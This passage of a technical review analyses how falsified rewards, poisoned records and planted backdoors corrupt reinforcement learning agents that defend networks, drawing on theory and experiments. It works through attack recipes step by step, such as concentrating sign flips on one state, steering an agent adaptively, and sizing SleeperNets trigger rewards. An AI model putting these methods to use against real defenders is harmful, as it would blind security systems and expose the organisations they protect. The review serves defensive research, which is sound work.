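### Frozen policies and online learning

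The effect of a false report depends on when it arrives. Huang and colleagues divide the use of reinforcement learning into training, testing and execution. During training, the agent can learn a bad policy from a false report. During testing, a false report can make a bad policy look good enough to deploy. During execution, it can cause a wrong response, but a frozen policy does not learn from it and works as before once accurate reports return.

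If a policy is frozen before deployment, an attacker can corrupt what it learns only through the training pipeline, which includes the simulated attackers and users and any measurements used to build the simulator. Hammar and Stadler took their alert counts from an emulated network they controlled. If a company instead measured its live network while an intruder was inside, the simulator could reproduce the intruder's traffic as normal activity.

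Developers often train agents in simulators that other people wrote. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presents an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator developer subtly alters how the simulated world behaves without changing the rewards. An agent trained in that simulator acquires a backdoor that the simulator's developer can use after deployment. The demonstration involved a small wheeled robot, so it does not show how well the attack would work on a network defender.

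An attacker may not need to change the simulator. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies one agent in a multi-agent environment and has no more access than a harmless participant would. Part of the attacker's policy plays normally, while the other part acts so that the victim earns reward for learning a chosen sequence of actions. The attacker can later trigger that sequence with particular moves of its own, made in a set order. A cyber gym might be similarly vulnerable if its developers used third-party attacker or user agents.

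An attacker can tamper with a policy after training, even if it is frozen. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) demonstrates backdoors added at that stage, and recommends checking the model's origin and the integrity of its supply chain. These attacks change the finished system directly rather than through false feedback.

A frozen policy can also become outdated. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) explains that a defender can face threats it did not train for when the network's layout or attackers' strategies and capabilities change. The proposed method first trains attackers to use new kinds of attack, then adapts the defender to them. The defender therefore learns from attackers that its developers created, and a live intruder cannot directly influence the feedback.

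An organisation that retrains its policy on recent logs, for example every month, gives an attacker who can falsify those logs a new opportunity each time to corrupt the policy. Some designs reduce the need for retraining. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built agents that can defend networks with different numbers of machines without retraining.

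With online learning, every update is an opportunity to falsify feedback. An agent that learns every 30 seconds receives 2,880 rewards a day, all computed from reports about the network it is defending. If its replay memory holds the latest 100,000 steps, it can keep reusing a false reward for almost five weeks. An online learner can recover once accurate feedback returns, if it still tries the responses it has learned to avoid. A frozen policy with the same fault keeps it until someone retrains it.

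Online learners also need their feedback on time. Huang and colleagues point out that a learner working from stored data can tolerate some delay, because it starts training only after the data has been collected. An online learner may have to choose its next action before feedback on the last one arrives. An attacker could therefore disrupt it by blocking or delaying accurate reports, without falsifying any. Huang and colleagues found few studies of such attacks, and most of the research they reviewed concerned false values.

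*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains a defender on an emulated company network with real software and simulated users. The defender uses the emulated network only to collect data, from which it builds its own model of the network. It makes most policy updates using sequences of events that the model generates. If some of the collected data were false, the model could repeat the error in many of these sequences.

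Evasion works even against a frozen policy that learned from accurate feedback. Zhang and colleagues attacked a finished deep Q-network detector with white-box access, changing only packet counts, packet sizes and connection duration. They recalculated eight related features to keep the altered records consistent, and their best method fooled the detector more often than the six others they compared it with. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026), in *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported a success rate of up to 48.9%, but they used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, and the detectors were ordinary classifiers. The attacker was trained on a surrogate model and then added bytes, packets and delays to malicious traffic without receiving any feedback from the target. The 48.9% is a white-box average over 16 combinations of dataset and detector,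 and a slower, conventional attack reached 58.9%. In the black-box tests, success rates ranged from 0 to 64% and averaged about 21%. These figures measure how often finished detectors miss disguised traffic and do not measure how easily false feedback could mistrain one.

### Deployed systems and recorded incidents

None of the research papers, surveys and official statements cited here identifies a reinforcement learning defender that keeps learning on a production network, or documents an incident in which false feedback corrupted one. Product documentation and incident databases may contain such cases. An attack could also have gone unnoticed, because a policy that learned from false rewards may look like one that learned badly by chance.

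The closest example to a deployment comes from a research programme run by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One aim was to train an agent in a simulator called PrimAITE and transfer it to PalisAIDE, a test environment that runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues describe PalisAIDE as a real system and report that the transfer had some success but took a lot of engineering. A trained agent can be transferred without continuing to learn, so this result is not evidence that online learning is in use.

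Nyberg and colleagues tested their agents in a virtual network with an automated attacker and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker out of the machines while limiting the disruption from their own defensive actions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did better overall than those following hand-written rules and came closest to the performance of human operators.

In this research, "operational network" can mean an emulated network. *FOE-Dreamer* uses the term this way and states that it does not include production networks with real attackers and users. The paper also notes that every exploratory action on a production network has an operational downside, which gives organisations a reason to avoid online learning even when no one is falsifying the feedback.

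*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) devotes a chapter to an online learning method for defending networks against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who may stay hidden in a network for a long time. Hammar evaluated the method on CSLE, an experimental platform.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that autonomous defence is not yet ready to rely on. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon contrasted the clear signals attackers receive, such as an exploit that works, with defensive work, which "doesn't always have a clear success state". A mistaken defensive action can also cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, for example when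 a new firewall rule breaks a business function.

Chismon was writing about AI agents in general, but the lack of a clear measure of success is a particular problem for a system that learns from rewards. For now, Chismon proposes that a person weigh each action and take responsibility for it. This would stop some bad responses before they took effect. But if the agent also learned from the person's decisions, an attacker who misled that person could still corrupt its feedback.

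## How false rewards push a correct response down the ranking

The damage a false reward does depends on which response it scores. Suppose an agent protects a company network, and its detector reports that a file server is compromised. In this state, isolating the server has a true average reward of 0.6, and waiting has one of 0.2. Assume for now that both responses lead to the same later events, so only these averages determine their ranking and isolating is the correct response.

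### Random flips and targeted flips

Imagine a fault that reverses the sign of each reward with probability p, regardless of the state or the action. A response whose true average is m then appears to earn

(1 − p) m + p (−m) = (1 − 2p) m

Both averages shrink by the same factor, so isolating has the higher average until p reaches one half. Both averages are 0 when p is one half, and the order reverses when p is larger.

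Suppose the true average reward is 0.6 for isolating and 0.2 for waiting. If an attacker flips the sign of each reward for isolating with probability p and leaves the rewards for waiting unchanged, the average for isolating falls to 0.6 (1 − 2p). Isolating then ranks below waiting when p exceeds one third.

| Share flipped | Isolating, all rewards at risk | Waiting, all rewards at risk | Isolating, only its own rewards at risk | Waiting, untouched |
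|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

An attacker who can see each reward before changing it needs fewer flips. If every reward is either +1 or −1, an average of 0.6 means that isolating earns +1 four times out of five. The attacker flips only the +1s, because flipping a −1 would help the defender. Each flip lowers the total by 2, so the order reverses once the attacker flips more than a fifth of all the rewards for isolating.

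Random flips do less harm to the ranking, but they slow learning. They shrink the gap between the two averages from 0.4 to 0.4 (1 − 2p), and the number of samples an agent needs to notice a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap's size. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derived a similar factor for a learner that knows the error rates and corrects for them. In their model, a high reward becomes low with probability e₊, and a low reward becomes high with probability e₋. Their upper bound on the samples needed grows with 1 / (1 − e₊ − e₋)². This factor is 6.25 if both error rates are 30%, and 100 if both are 45%.

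Unequal error rates also add a constant to the reward at every step, in addition to shrinking the rewards. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward an agent sees becomes (1 − e₊ − e₋) r + (e₋ − e₊). The constant makes no difference if every episode has the same length. It can change the ranking if a response ends the episode, as the last response did in Hammar and Stadler's model, because a small bonus at every step favours responses that keep the episode going.

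These results hold only because the errors follow a fixed pattern that does not depend on the state or the action. Wang and colleagues contrast them with a "No Free Lunch" theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that without some assumption about how rewards become corrupted, corruption can mislead any agent.

### A small budget spent in one state

Suppose the agent learns from 10,000 stored experiences and the attacker can falsify 5% of them, or 500. Researchers have used the same rate in an experiment with flipped rewards. If 300 of the stored experiences involve the compromised file server, 500 random flips would hit about 15 of those. The averages would fall to 0.54 and 0.18, and the agent would still isolate the server.

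An attacker who aims the same budget at this one state can cover all 300 experiences with 200 to spare, but needs far fewer. If the agent isolated the server in half of the 300 cases, flipping 51 of those 150 rewards at random would be enough, on average, to reverse the order. If the rewards are +1 and −1 and the attacker flips only the +1s, 31 flips are enough. Those 31 flips change 0.31% of the data and lower the average reward across all 10,000 experiences by only about 0.006.

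It is therefore hard to judge how dangerous an attack is from the percentage of falsified rewards without also knowing where they fall.

### How fast the ranking changes, and why it stays changed

An agent that learns online can change its ranking in a few steps. Let the learning rate be 0.1, and let every true reward for isolating be exactly 0.6. Four false rewards of −0.6 in a row take the agent's estimate from

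0.6 → 0.48 → 0.372 → 0.275 → 0.187

Waiting, at 0.2, now ranks first.

The mistake remains even if the attacker stops here, because the agent corrects its estimate for isolating only when it isolates. Suppose it has 68 possible actions and picks one at random 5% of the time. It then tries isolation in this state about once in 1,360 visits (0.05 / 68). A single true reward of 0.6 would raise the estimate to 0.229 and restore the correct ranking. But if the agent takes a step every 30 seconds and 3% of its steps fall in this state, 1,360 visits take about 16 days, and there is a 37% chance that it still hasn't tried isolation by then.

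The opposite mistake corrects itself quickly. Suppose the attacker had instead raised the estimate for waiting to 0.65. The agent would wait twice, receive a true reward of 0.2 each time, and lower its estimate to about 0.56, below the 0.6 for isolating. The agent corrects an overrated response by repeatedly choosing it, but it almost never tries an underrated one. An attacker therefore gets a more lasting effect by lowering the estimate for the correct response than by raising the estimate for a wrong one.

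The range of possible rewards also matters. If the reward rule allows −10 for a serious failure, one false reward of −10 lowers the estimate for isolating from 0.6 to −0.46. The agent then needs ten true rewards to restore the ranking, which takes about five months because it tries isolating only once in 1,360 visits. Large penalties help an agent learn quickly about disasters, but they also let an attacker do more damage with each false reward.

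This arithmetic applies to a learner that uses each reward once and discards it. A learner with a large replay memory roughly averages over all its stored rewards, so four false rewards among 150 for isolating would lower the estimate for isolating only to about 0.57. The attacker would have to falsify about a third of the stored rewards, as in the earlier calculation. But once isolating has dropped to second place, the memory gains few new examples of it, and the false ones stay until newer steps replace them.

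### How large the changes have to be

Some attacks fail however long they last, because each change is too small. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) proved a limit of this kind for Q-learning, using costs instead of rewards. Their attacker always gives the same false cost for the same action in the same state.

Q-learning provably still converges when an attacker falsifies the costs it learns from, as long as the false costs are bounded. The agent learns the Q-values that would be correct if the false costs were true, so a smooth learning curve is not evidence that the feedback was accurate.

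They then limited how far the Q-values can move. If the attacker changes each cost by at most Δ, the change in any Q-value is at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is ten times the change in a single cost. To reverse a ranking, the attacker can push the correct response down by this amount and the wrong one up by the same amount. If the Q-values differ by G, the attack must fail when

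Δ < (1 − γ) G / 2

Huang and Zhu call the set of false costs within this limit the "robust region". They illustrate it with a hydroelectric reservoir that has three water levels and one valve, which the agent can open or shut. The attacker wants the agent to keep the valve shut when the reservoir is full, so that it overflows. The Q-values of opening and shutting the valve at that level differ by about 35.3, and the discount factor is 0.8, so an attacker who changes each cost by less than 3.53 cannot succeed.

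An attacker whose false costs fall just outside the robust region may still fail. With the costs and probabilities in the reservoir example, the smallest change that works is about 17.7, five times the guaranteed limit. The guaranteed limit is low because it assumes the worst case, where every false cost adds to the same gap at every later step.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, extended the lower limit to attackers who change their false rewards over time, even in response to what the agent has learned. They also proved an upper limit. Some attack succeeds whenever

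Δ > (1 + γ) G / 2

where G is the largest gap in any state whose response the attacker wants to change. The proof works backwards. The attacker writes down a table of Q-values with the correct response lowered by a little more than G/2 and the preferred one raised by as much. Each reward equals a Q-value minus γ times the best Q-value that follows, so no reward has to change by more than about G/2 + γG/2.

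Suppose isolating has a Q-value of 0.6 and waiting has a Q-value of 0.2, so the gap G is 0.4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, reward changes below 0.02 must fail and changes above 0.38 can succeed. Between those limits, the outcome depends on how the states connect. If γ is 0, both limits are 0.2, and lowering the reward for isolating by 0.2 while raising the reward for waiting by 0.2 produces a tie.

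All these limits shrink as the gap between the two responses' Q-values shrinks. When the Q-values are nearly equal, a tiny change can reverse their order, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The attack may also matter less in that case, because the agent loses little by picking the slightly worse response. It is dangerous when one response earns only slightly more under the reward rule but is far better for the organisation.

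### Changing a response without touching its reward

So far the attacker has falsified rewards in the state where the wrong response is to appear. Huang and Zhu proved exactly when a set of false costs leads Q-learning to the attacker's policy, and costs elsewhere count too. For every state s and every action a that the attacker does not want, the false costs c̃ must satisfy

c̃(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V†(s′) > V†(s)

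- V†(s) is the total false cost, with discounting, of following the attacker's policy from state s.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states.

In words, departing once from the attacker's policy must appear to cost more than following it. V† includes the costs of later states, so an attacker can change the response in one state by falsifying costs in another.

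Suppose that isolating the file server always leads to an inspection by technicians and waiting never does. With γ = 0.9, lowering the reward for the inspection by 0.45 lowers the Q-value of isolating by about 0.41. This is more than the gap of 0.4 between isolating and waiting, so waiting now ranks first even though every reward for isolating is true.

In the reservoir example, an attacker who could falsify costs only at the highest water level could impose a bad policy at the two lower levels. The attacker makes the cost of a full reservoir look extremely high. The agent then keeps the valve open at the lower levels to keep the reservoir from filling, and it runs short of water. Whether an attacker can do this by falsifying costs in a given set of states depends on the probabilities of moving between states, and Huang and Zhu give a test for it. In a network, the equivalent attacker falsifies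 reports from a few machines to change how the agent treats others.

### Poisoned records

Falsifying stored data is easier in one respect, because the attacker can study all of it before changing anything. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that works from a fixed set of records. The learner estimates the average reward for each state and action and the probabilities of the next state, then computes the best policy from these estimates. The attacker can change any stored reward by any amount but does not change states or actions.

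Ma and colleagues proved that such an attacker can teach the learner any policy, provided that every action appears at least once in every state. Their proof includes a method for choosing the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the attacker could set the reward for each preferred action to 0.1 and the reward for every other action to −0.9. Each preferred action then has a Q-value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, and every other action has a Q-value of −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.

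That recipe changes every reward, which a cautious attacker would avoid. Ma and colleagues therefore turned the search for the attack that changes the rewards least into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve exactly. They proved that the largest change to any single reward has the same lower and upper limits as in Q-learning, apart from a small safety margin. The total change can grow in proportion to the number of records, because the learner averages over all of them.

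Their examples show how few rewards may need to change. In one, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, and the short route passes through squares that each carry a penalty of 10 points. With the true rewards, the agent learns to take the longer route. The attacker left the rewards along both routes unchanged and added 3.27 to only one reward, the one for moving "up" after reaching the goal. The agent could collect that reward repeatedly, so reaching the goal sooner became worth two penalties of 10, and the agent switched to the short route.

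In a second grid, the attack changed the rewards of 12 of 124 state-action pairs. In a simulated vehicle, it changed 10 of 400 rewards, and the vehicle drove to the attacker's destination instead of its own. The changes to the vehicle's rewards totaled 5.44, compared with a total size of 2,089 for the original rewards.

These attacks were small because the attacker knew everything the learner knew and could compute which rewards mattered most. Ten accidental errors in 400 rewards would not necessarily have the same effect. In the vehicle example, the controller could learn only certain simple rules, so the attacker had to pick a target that one of those rules could produce.

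### Attackers who watch the agent learn

An attacker who falsifies rewards during online learning has to wait for the agent to reach the right state. Zhang and colleagues studied how long this takes. Their attacker has white-box access, so it can read the state, action, reward and the agent's Q-values at every step. An *adaptive* attack uses the Q-values to choose each false reward, while a *non-adaptive* attack ignores them and always gives the same false reward for the same event.

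The main example is a row of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's total reward and reaching the goal adds 1, so the agent should always move right. The attacker wants the agent to move left into the wall whenever it is on the leftmost square.

An agent that prefers moving right rarely reaches the far left end. If 10% of its moves are random and half of those go left, it moves left only 5% of the time, and the expected time to reach that end grows about 19-fold with every extra square. The same lack of exploration made the mistake about the file server last so long, but here it delays the attacker.

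The adaptive attack removes the delay by steering the agent:

1. The attacker lists the target states and starts with the one farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. It gives false rewards that make the agent head for that state.
3. Once the agent arrives, the attacker falsifies rewards there until the preferred action ranks first.
4. It moves to the next state on the list and leaves the earlier lessons intact.

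When each change could be as large as 1, this attack left the agent's policy different from the attacker's for an average of about 30 steps out of 100,000. A version refined with deep reinforcement learning reduced that to 13 steps. For a hand-built non-adaptive attack limited to changes of 0.2, the figure was about 9,430 steps. The smaller limit explains part of that difference, but the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly with a higher limit. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

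Both kinds of attack still worked at 0.1, although the proof guarantees success only above 0.132 in this example. Attacks are guaranteed to fail only below 0.0069, so the provably safe range was tiny on this small problem.

The general claim is that adaptive attacks need a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while non-adaptive ones need exponentially many. The proofs support something narrower. For non-adaptive attacks, the exponential figure is an upper bound, supported by the row of squares, and not a proof that every such attack is slow. For adaptive attacks, the polynomial bound requires large changes, few target states and a layout that an agent can cross reasonably fast. The bound contains the term

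(number of actions / exploration rate)ᵏ

where k is the number of target states. For an agent with 68 actions and 5% exploration, this term is 1,360 for one target state and about 1.8 million for two. A real attack might be much faster than its upper bound, but the theorem offers an attacker little assurance against an agent with that many actions.

### When a cheap attack is impossible

The attack on stored data relied on rewards of unlimited size, but many reward rules have a fixed range. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed range can defeat an attacker who changes only rewards. They considered rewards between 0 and 1 and let the attacker falsify a reward only when the agent departs from the attacker's policy. Without that restriction, an attacker might have to keep falsifying rewards even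 after the agent had learned the policy.

A small network example shows why the attack can fail. Suppose each episode has two steps, and the attacker wants the agent to wait.

- Isolating always leads to a clean network, which earns a true reward of 1.
- Waiting earns 0.2 at once and leads to a clean network 10% of the time, so it earns 0.3 in all. A compromised network earns nothing.

The lowest false reward the attacker can give for isolating is 0. Isolating then still earns 0 + 1 = 1, which is above 0.3. Most of its value comes from a later state, where the agent already does what the attacker wants and the rewards are true. If rewards had no lower limit, a false reward of −1 for isolating would reduce its total to 0 and the attack would work.

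An attacker who also controls the agent's commands can get around this. When the agent tries to isolate, the attacker carries out "wait" instead and reports a reward of 0. Isolating then appears to lead to the same future as waiting, but with a worse reward. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination can impose any policy, even if the attacker knows nothing about how the environment works. The proof only requires the learner to be efficient in a standard sense, meaning that its total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with √T over T episodes.

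The number of steps the attacker must falsify grows at about the same rate, because the attacker intervenes only when the agent departs from the target policy. A hundred times as many episodes require only about ten times as many falsified steps, so the share of steps that are falsified shrinks towards zero. If rewards are unbounded, the attacker can impose any policy by changing rewards alone, with the number of falsified steps growing at about this rate.

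In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for a test that separates vulnerable problems from robust ones. They studied *linear Markov decision processes*, in which a list of features describes each pair of state and action, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are weighted sums of those features. A table with one entry for every such pair is a special case.

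The test searches for false rewards that meet three conditions:

1. The attacker's action beats every other action by some margin, in every state that the attacker's policy visits.
2. The rewards for the attacker's own actions stay as they are, so the attacker pays nothing once the agent obeys.
3. The weights behind the false rewards stay within a fixed size.

If the largest possible margin is above zero, the attacker can impose the policy on any learner whose average loss shrinks to zero over time, and the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the margin is zero or negative, the problem is "intrinsically robust", and a successful attack has to keep tampering at a roughly constant rate. The proof for a negative margin shows that one standard learning algorithm, LSVI-UCB, withstands any attack whose total tampering grows more slowly than the number of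 episodes. An attacker may still do well against a different learner, or over a short period with heavy tampering.

Shared features can make an attack fail even when single rewards are easy to change. Suppose an agent describes waiting by the number 1 and isolating by the number 3, and estimates the reward for each by multiplying its number by one learned weight. With a weight of 0.2, it correctly estimates 0.2 for waiting and 0.6 for isolating. An attacker who wants the agent to wait falsifies only the rewards for isolating. These false rewards can lower the weight for a while, but every true reward for waiting pulls it back toward 0.2, which also pulls the estimate for isolating back toward 0.6.

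The entries in a table are not linked this way, so the table's robustness has to come from limits on the rewards. The neural networks in most response agents share information between states, but in a more complex way than the theorem assumes.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked their test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. They trained a program to find features that made each task approximately linear, and collected 100 versions that the test rated vulnerable and 100 it rated robust. The attack imposed its policy in 97% to 100% of cases in the vulnerable versions, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases in the robust ones. The same task could be rated vulnerable in one run and robust in another, because the program found different features. The rating and the theorem's guarantee therefore apply only to a particular description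 of a task.

They also designed an attack for an attacker who must estimate the environment during the attack. Its proven attack cost grows as T^¾, faster than √T but slower than T. The proof requires several further assumptions, including a particular type of learner. The attack stops if the attacker's estimates never meet the required conditions, but stopping does not prove that the problem is robust.

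### How far the assumptions fit a security system

The proofs that small reward changes must fail offer little protection to a typical response agent, because security rewards change in large steps. In the office workstation example, with γ = 0.9, the Q-values for a compromised machine were −1 for isolating and −10.9 for waiting. Reward changes below about 0.5 must fail, and changes above 9.4 can succeed. A false report that hides an active intruder changes the reward by 10, from −10 to 0.

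That comparison leaves out one way in which an attacker who controls only the detector's reports has a harder task than the attackers in the theorems. The theorems assume that the agent sees the true state and that only the reward is false. When one detector report supplies both, hiding the intruder also changes the state the agent sees to "clean". The agent then learns that waiting is harmless on a clean machine, which is true, and its ranking of responses for a compromised machine stays the same. To lower the value of isolation in the "compromised" state, the attacker has to let the detector report the compromise first and then falsify later reports, for example by making the cleaned machine still look infected.

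The same false report can also help the attacker because the agent doesn't respond to an intrusion it doesn't see. These proofs cover only what the agent learns, so none of them includes the intrusions it misses in the meantime as part of the attack.

Most attackers in the theorems also know more than a real intruder is likely to. Huang and Zhu distinguish an "omniscient" attacker, who knows every true cost and every probability, from a "peer" who sees only what the agent sees, an "ignorant" one who sees only past costs, and a "blind" one who sees nothing. Only an omniscient attacker can compute the smallest change to the costs that will mislead the agent, and on a company network even the defenders seldom know the probabilities. The combined attack on rewards and commands doesn't require this knowledge, but the attacker must be able to replace the agent's commands.

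Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that an agent recovers from small false rewards holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. An agent that stops exploring after deployment doesn't meet the first condition. One that tries isolation once in 1,360 visits meets it in theory, but an intruder could finish long before the agent recovers.

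The √T theorems apply over very many episodes and measure the attacker's effort by the size or number of the changes. That may be the wrong measure for an intruder. Someone who already controls a machine can send a thousand false reports from it as easily as one, and the main drawback is a higher risk of discovery. A problem that is "intrinsically robust" because the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards would then give little protection against an intruder who can easily do so. An intruder may also need only one wrong response at the right moment, which is a much smaller goal than imposing a whole policy.

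All of these proofs assume that the environment follows fixed probabilities. In a live network, an opponent may change tactics when the agent's policy changes, so the true Q-values can change during the attack. The researchers tested their results on reservoirs, grids, vehicles and robots, but none tested an agent that defends a network.

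## Experiments with falsified rewards

Few researchers have falsified rewards while a network defender was learning. In their experiments, false rewards alone did much less damage than the proofs show is possible. The one attack that reliably changed a defender's behaviour also altered the record of the defender's actions.

### Flipping the sign of rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained a response agent to protect a critical server on an emulated network of 32 machines. The agent was a double deep Q-network, which uses a second neural network to avoid overestimating Q-values. During training, an attacker could flip the sign of between one and five of the agent's rewards in each round, up to a limit of 5% of all the rewards the agent collected.

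The attack took place inside the learner. In each round, the agent drew a batch of past experiences from its replay memory. Before the agent learned from them, the attacker computed an error, e, for each one, which is essentially the gap in square brackets in the Q-learning rule. The agent learns by reducing e², and the attacker wanted to increase it. The attacker considered only experiences where the reward r and the error e had opposite signs, because flipping the sign of such a reward always enlarges the error, and picked the one with the largest error.

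The flips did raise the agent's total error, and they slowed its learning, sometimes greatly. But the agent still learned the best actions.

A likely reason is that the attacker chose which rewards to falsify by the size of the error, regardless of which response they were for. In the file server example, four false rewards in a row were enough to push the estimate for isolating below the one for waiting. Han and colleagues' rule would not produce four in a row, because it flips a positive reward only while the agent's estimate is too high. If the calculation ignores later rewards, one flip lowers an estimate just above 0.6 to about 0.48. That is too low, so the rule does not flip the next rewards for isolating, and they raise the estimate again. A deep network's estimates move less neatly, and nobody has tested the explanation.

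The attacker in this experiment needed the agent's current weights, the batch the agent had just drawn, and the ability to edit that batch before the update. An intruder on an office machine would have none of these. A false reward from a tampered sensor would also behave differently, because it would enter the replay memory and the agent could draw it many times. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false rewards that arrive through the network.

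Han and colleagues tried the flips only on the double deep Q-network, although they also trained an actor-critic agent. They plotted the agent's error but gave no figure for the delay. A long delay could be serious for an agent that learns on a live network, because the agent would respond badly in the meantime. Han and colleagues also found that, with no attack under way, a 5% error in the size of the rewards could slow the agent's learning but did not stop it from learning the best actions.

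A year later, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, De Vel and colleagues, 2019) compared the same reward flips with three ways of falsifying reports about machines. The experiments again used the 32-machine network and gave the attacker white-box access. Flipping rewards and choosing false reports at random both had almost no effect on the actions the agent finally learned. In the most damaging attack, the attacker chose the false reports that made the agent least likely to take the best action.

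The remaining attack used false readings to change the rewards. This agent's reward depends partly on how many machines appear compromised, so a false reading can raise or lower it. The attacker lowered the reward when the agent took the best action and raised it when the agent took any other. This did less damage than the attack aimed directly at the best action, even though the attacker had to know the best action in advance. It is the closest of these tests to what an intruder might do because it needs no access to the program that computes the reward, although the attacker could falsify the report of any machine on the network.

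The comparison was unequal because the attacker could flip at most 5% of rewards but could falsify readings in every experience. Random false readings were just as frequent but had almost no effect, so the number of falsifications alone does not explain the difference.

### Lowering rewards when the agent does well

An experiment from wireless communications suggests that false rewards do more harm when the attacker concentrates on the agent's successes. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, simulated a radio transmitter that reaches its receivers through a panel of small reflectors. The agent sets the transmitter's beam and the reflectors, and its reward is the total data rate, minus a penalty for attempting to amplify signals at the panel without enough energy. The agent learns by *soft actor-critic*, which uses two critics and also rewards the agent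 for keeping its choices varied.

The attacker knows how the environment works and which learning algorithm the agent uses. Whenever the agent's estimated performance rises above a threshold, the attacker either flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. The threshold determines how often the attacker intervenes, with no separate limit on the share of rewards changed.

Lower thresholds, which led to more frequent attacks, did more damage. With the threshold at 1.8, shrinking the rewards held back learning more than flipping them did. Shrinking only the high rewards can reverse the ranking of settings, which would not happen if every reward shrank by the same factor. If an attacker halves any reward above 1.8, a setting that earns 2.0 appears to earn 1.0 and falls behind one that earns 1.5.

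Tashman and Cherkaoui also tested a simple defence with three steps:

1. The agent collects ten rewards before any attack begins and computes their mean and standard deviation.
2. It clips each later reward to a fixed range, from −2 to 2 in their simulation.
3. It discards the whole experience if the clipped reward lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards.

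Under sign flips, the undefended agent settled on a poor policy, while the defended agent kept a higher and steadier data rate. A strict limit of one standard deviation worked well. Tashman and Cherkaoui present these results as curves averaged over ten training runs. They assume that the first ten rewards are clean, and plot the defence only against sign flips and at one threshold.

The defence would probably work less well for a network defender, because some of the most important security rewards are rare and extreme. Suppose the clipping range allows penalties as low as −10, and recent rewards average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A limit of two standard deviations would accept only rewards from −2 to 0. The agent would then discard a true reward of −10 for a disrupted server and accept a false reward of 0 that hides a compromised machine.

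*When Critics Disagree* (2026) describes a different way to time the attack, also on a simulated wireless system with a soft actor-critic agent. The attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at steps where the agent's two critics disagree. Larger amounts consistently lowered the learning curve. The attacker must read both critics' estimates, which again requires access to the learner.

An engineering thesis, *Investigation of Poisoning Effects and Defensive Measures on Reinforcement Learning-based Intrusion Response* (2025), describes poisoning attacks on the training of an optimal-stopping agent for network defence. The tests ran on Hammar and Stadler's platform, CSLE, and measured how long intrusions lasted and how well the agent performed. The thesis also proposes a "MetaAgent", a program that adjusts the rewards to limit the damage. The abstract contains no figures, does not specify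 what the attacker could change, and acknowledges that limited computing power ruled out large experiments. The thesis is therefore weak evidence for either the attack or the correction.

### Planting a backdoor with false rewards

True rewards are the main obstacle to an attacker who falsifies only a small share of the feedback, because they keep correcting the agent's estimates. A backdoor attack avoids this problem by adding a *trigger*, a pattern that never occurs naturally, to a few of the states the agent learns from and falsifying the rewards in those states. The agent never receives true rewards in states with the trigger, so nothing corrects what it learns from the false ones. In all other states the rewards stay true or nearly true, so the agent learns to defend the network properly and behaves normally when developers test it without the trigger.

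The attacker must also choose the size of the false rewards. Suppose the attacker wants a response agent to wait whenever the trigger appears. The discounted future reward is −10 after isolating a machine and −40 after waiting. TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack from 2019, gives a fixed reward of +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. Waiting then totals 1 − 40 = −39 and isolating totals −1 − 10 = −11, so the agent still isolates the machine.

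Larger fixed rewards would work in this example, but *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that no fixed size works in every task. If the rewards are too small, later events outweigh them. If they are large, an agent may take a longer route to meet the trigger more often, which spoils its normal behaviour.

The SleeperNets attack adjusts each false reward to cancel whatever comes later:

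false reward = 1 − γV(s′) for the attacker's action

false reward = 0 − γV(s′) for any other action

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γV(s′) is −40 after waiting and −10 after isolating. The attacker therefore sets the false rewards to 41 for waiting and 10 for isolating. Adding γV(s′) to each reward gives totals of 1 and 0, so waiting ranks first. The attacker also changes the reward just before the trigger so that reaching the trigger appears no better or worse than an ordinary step.

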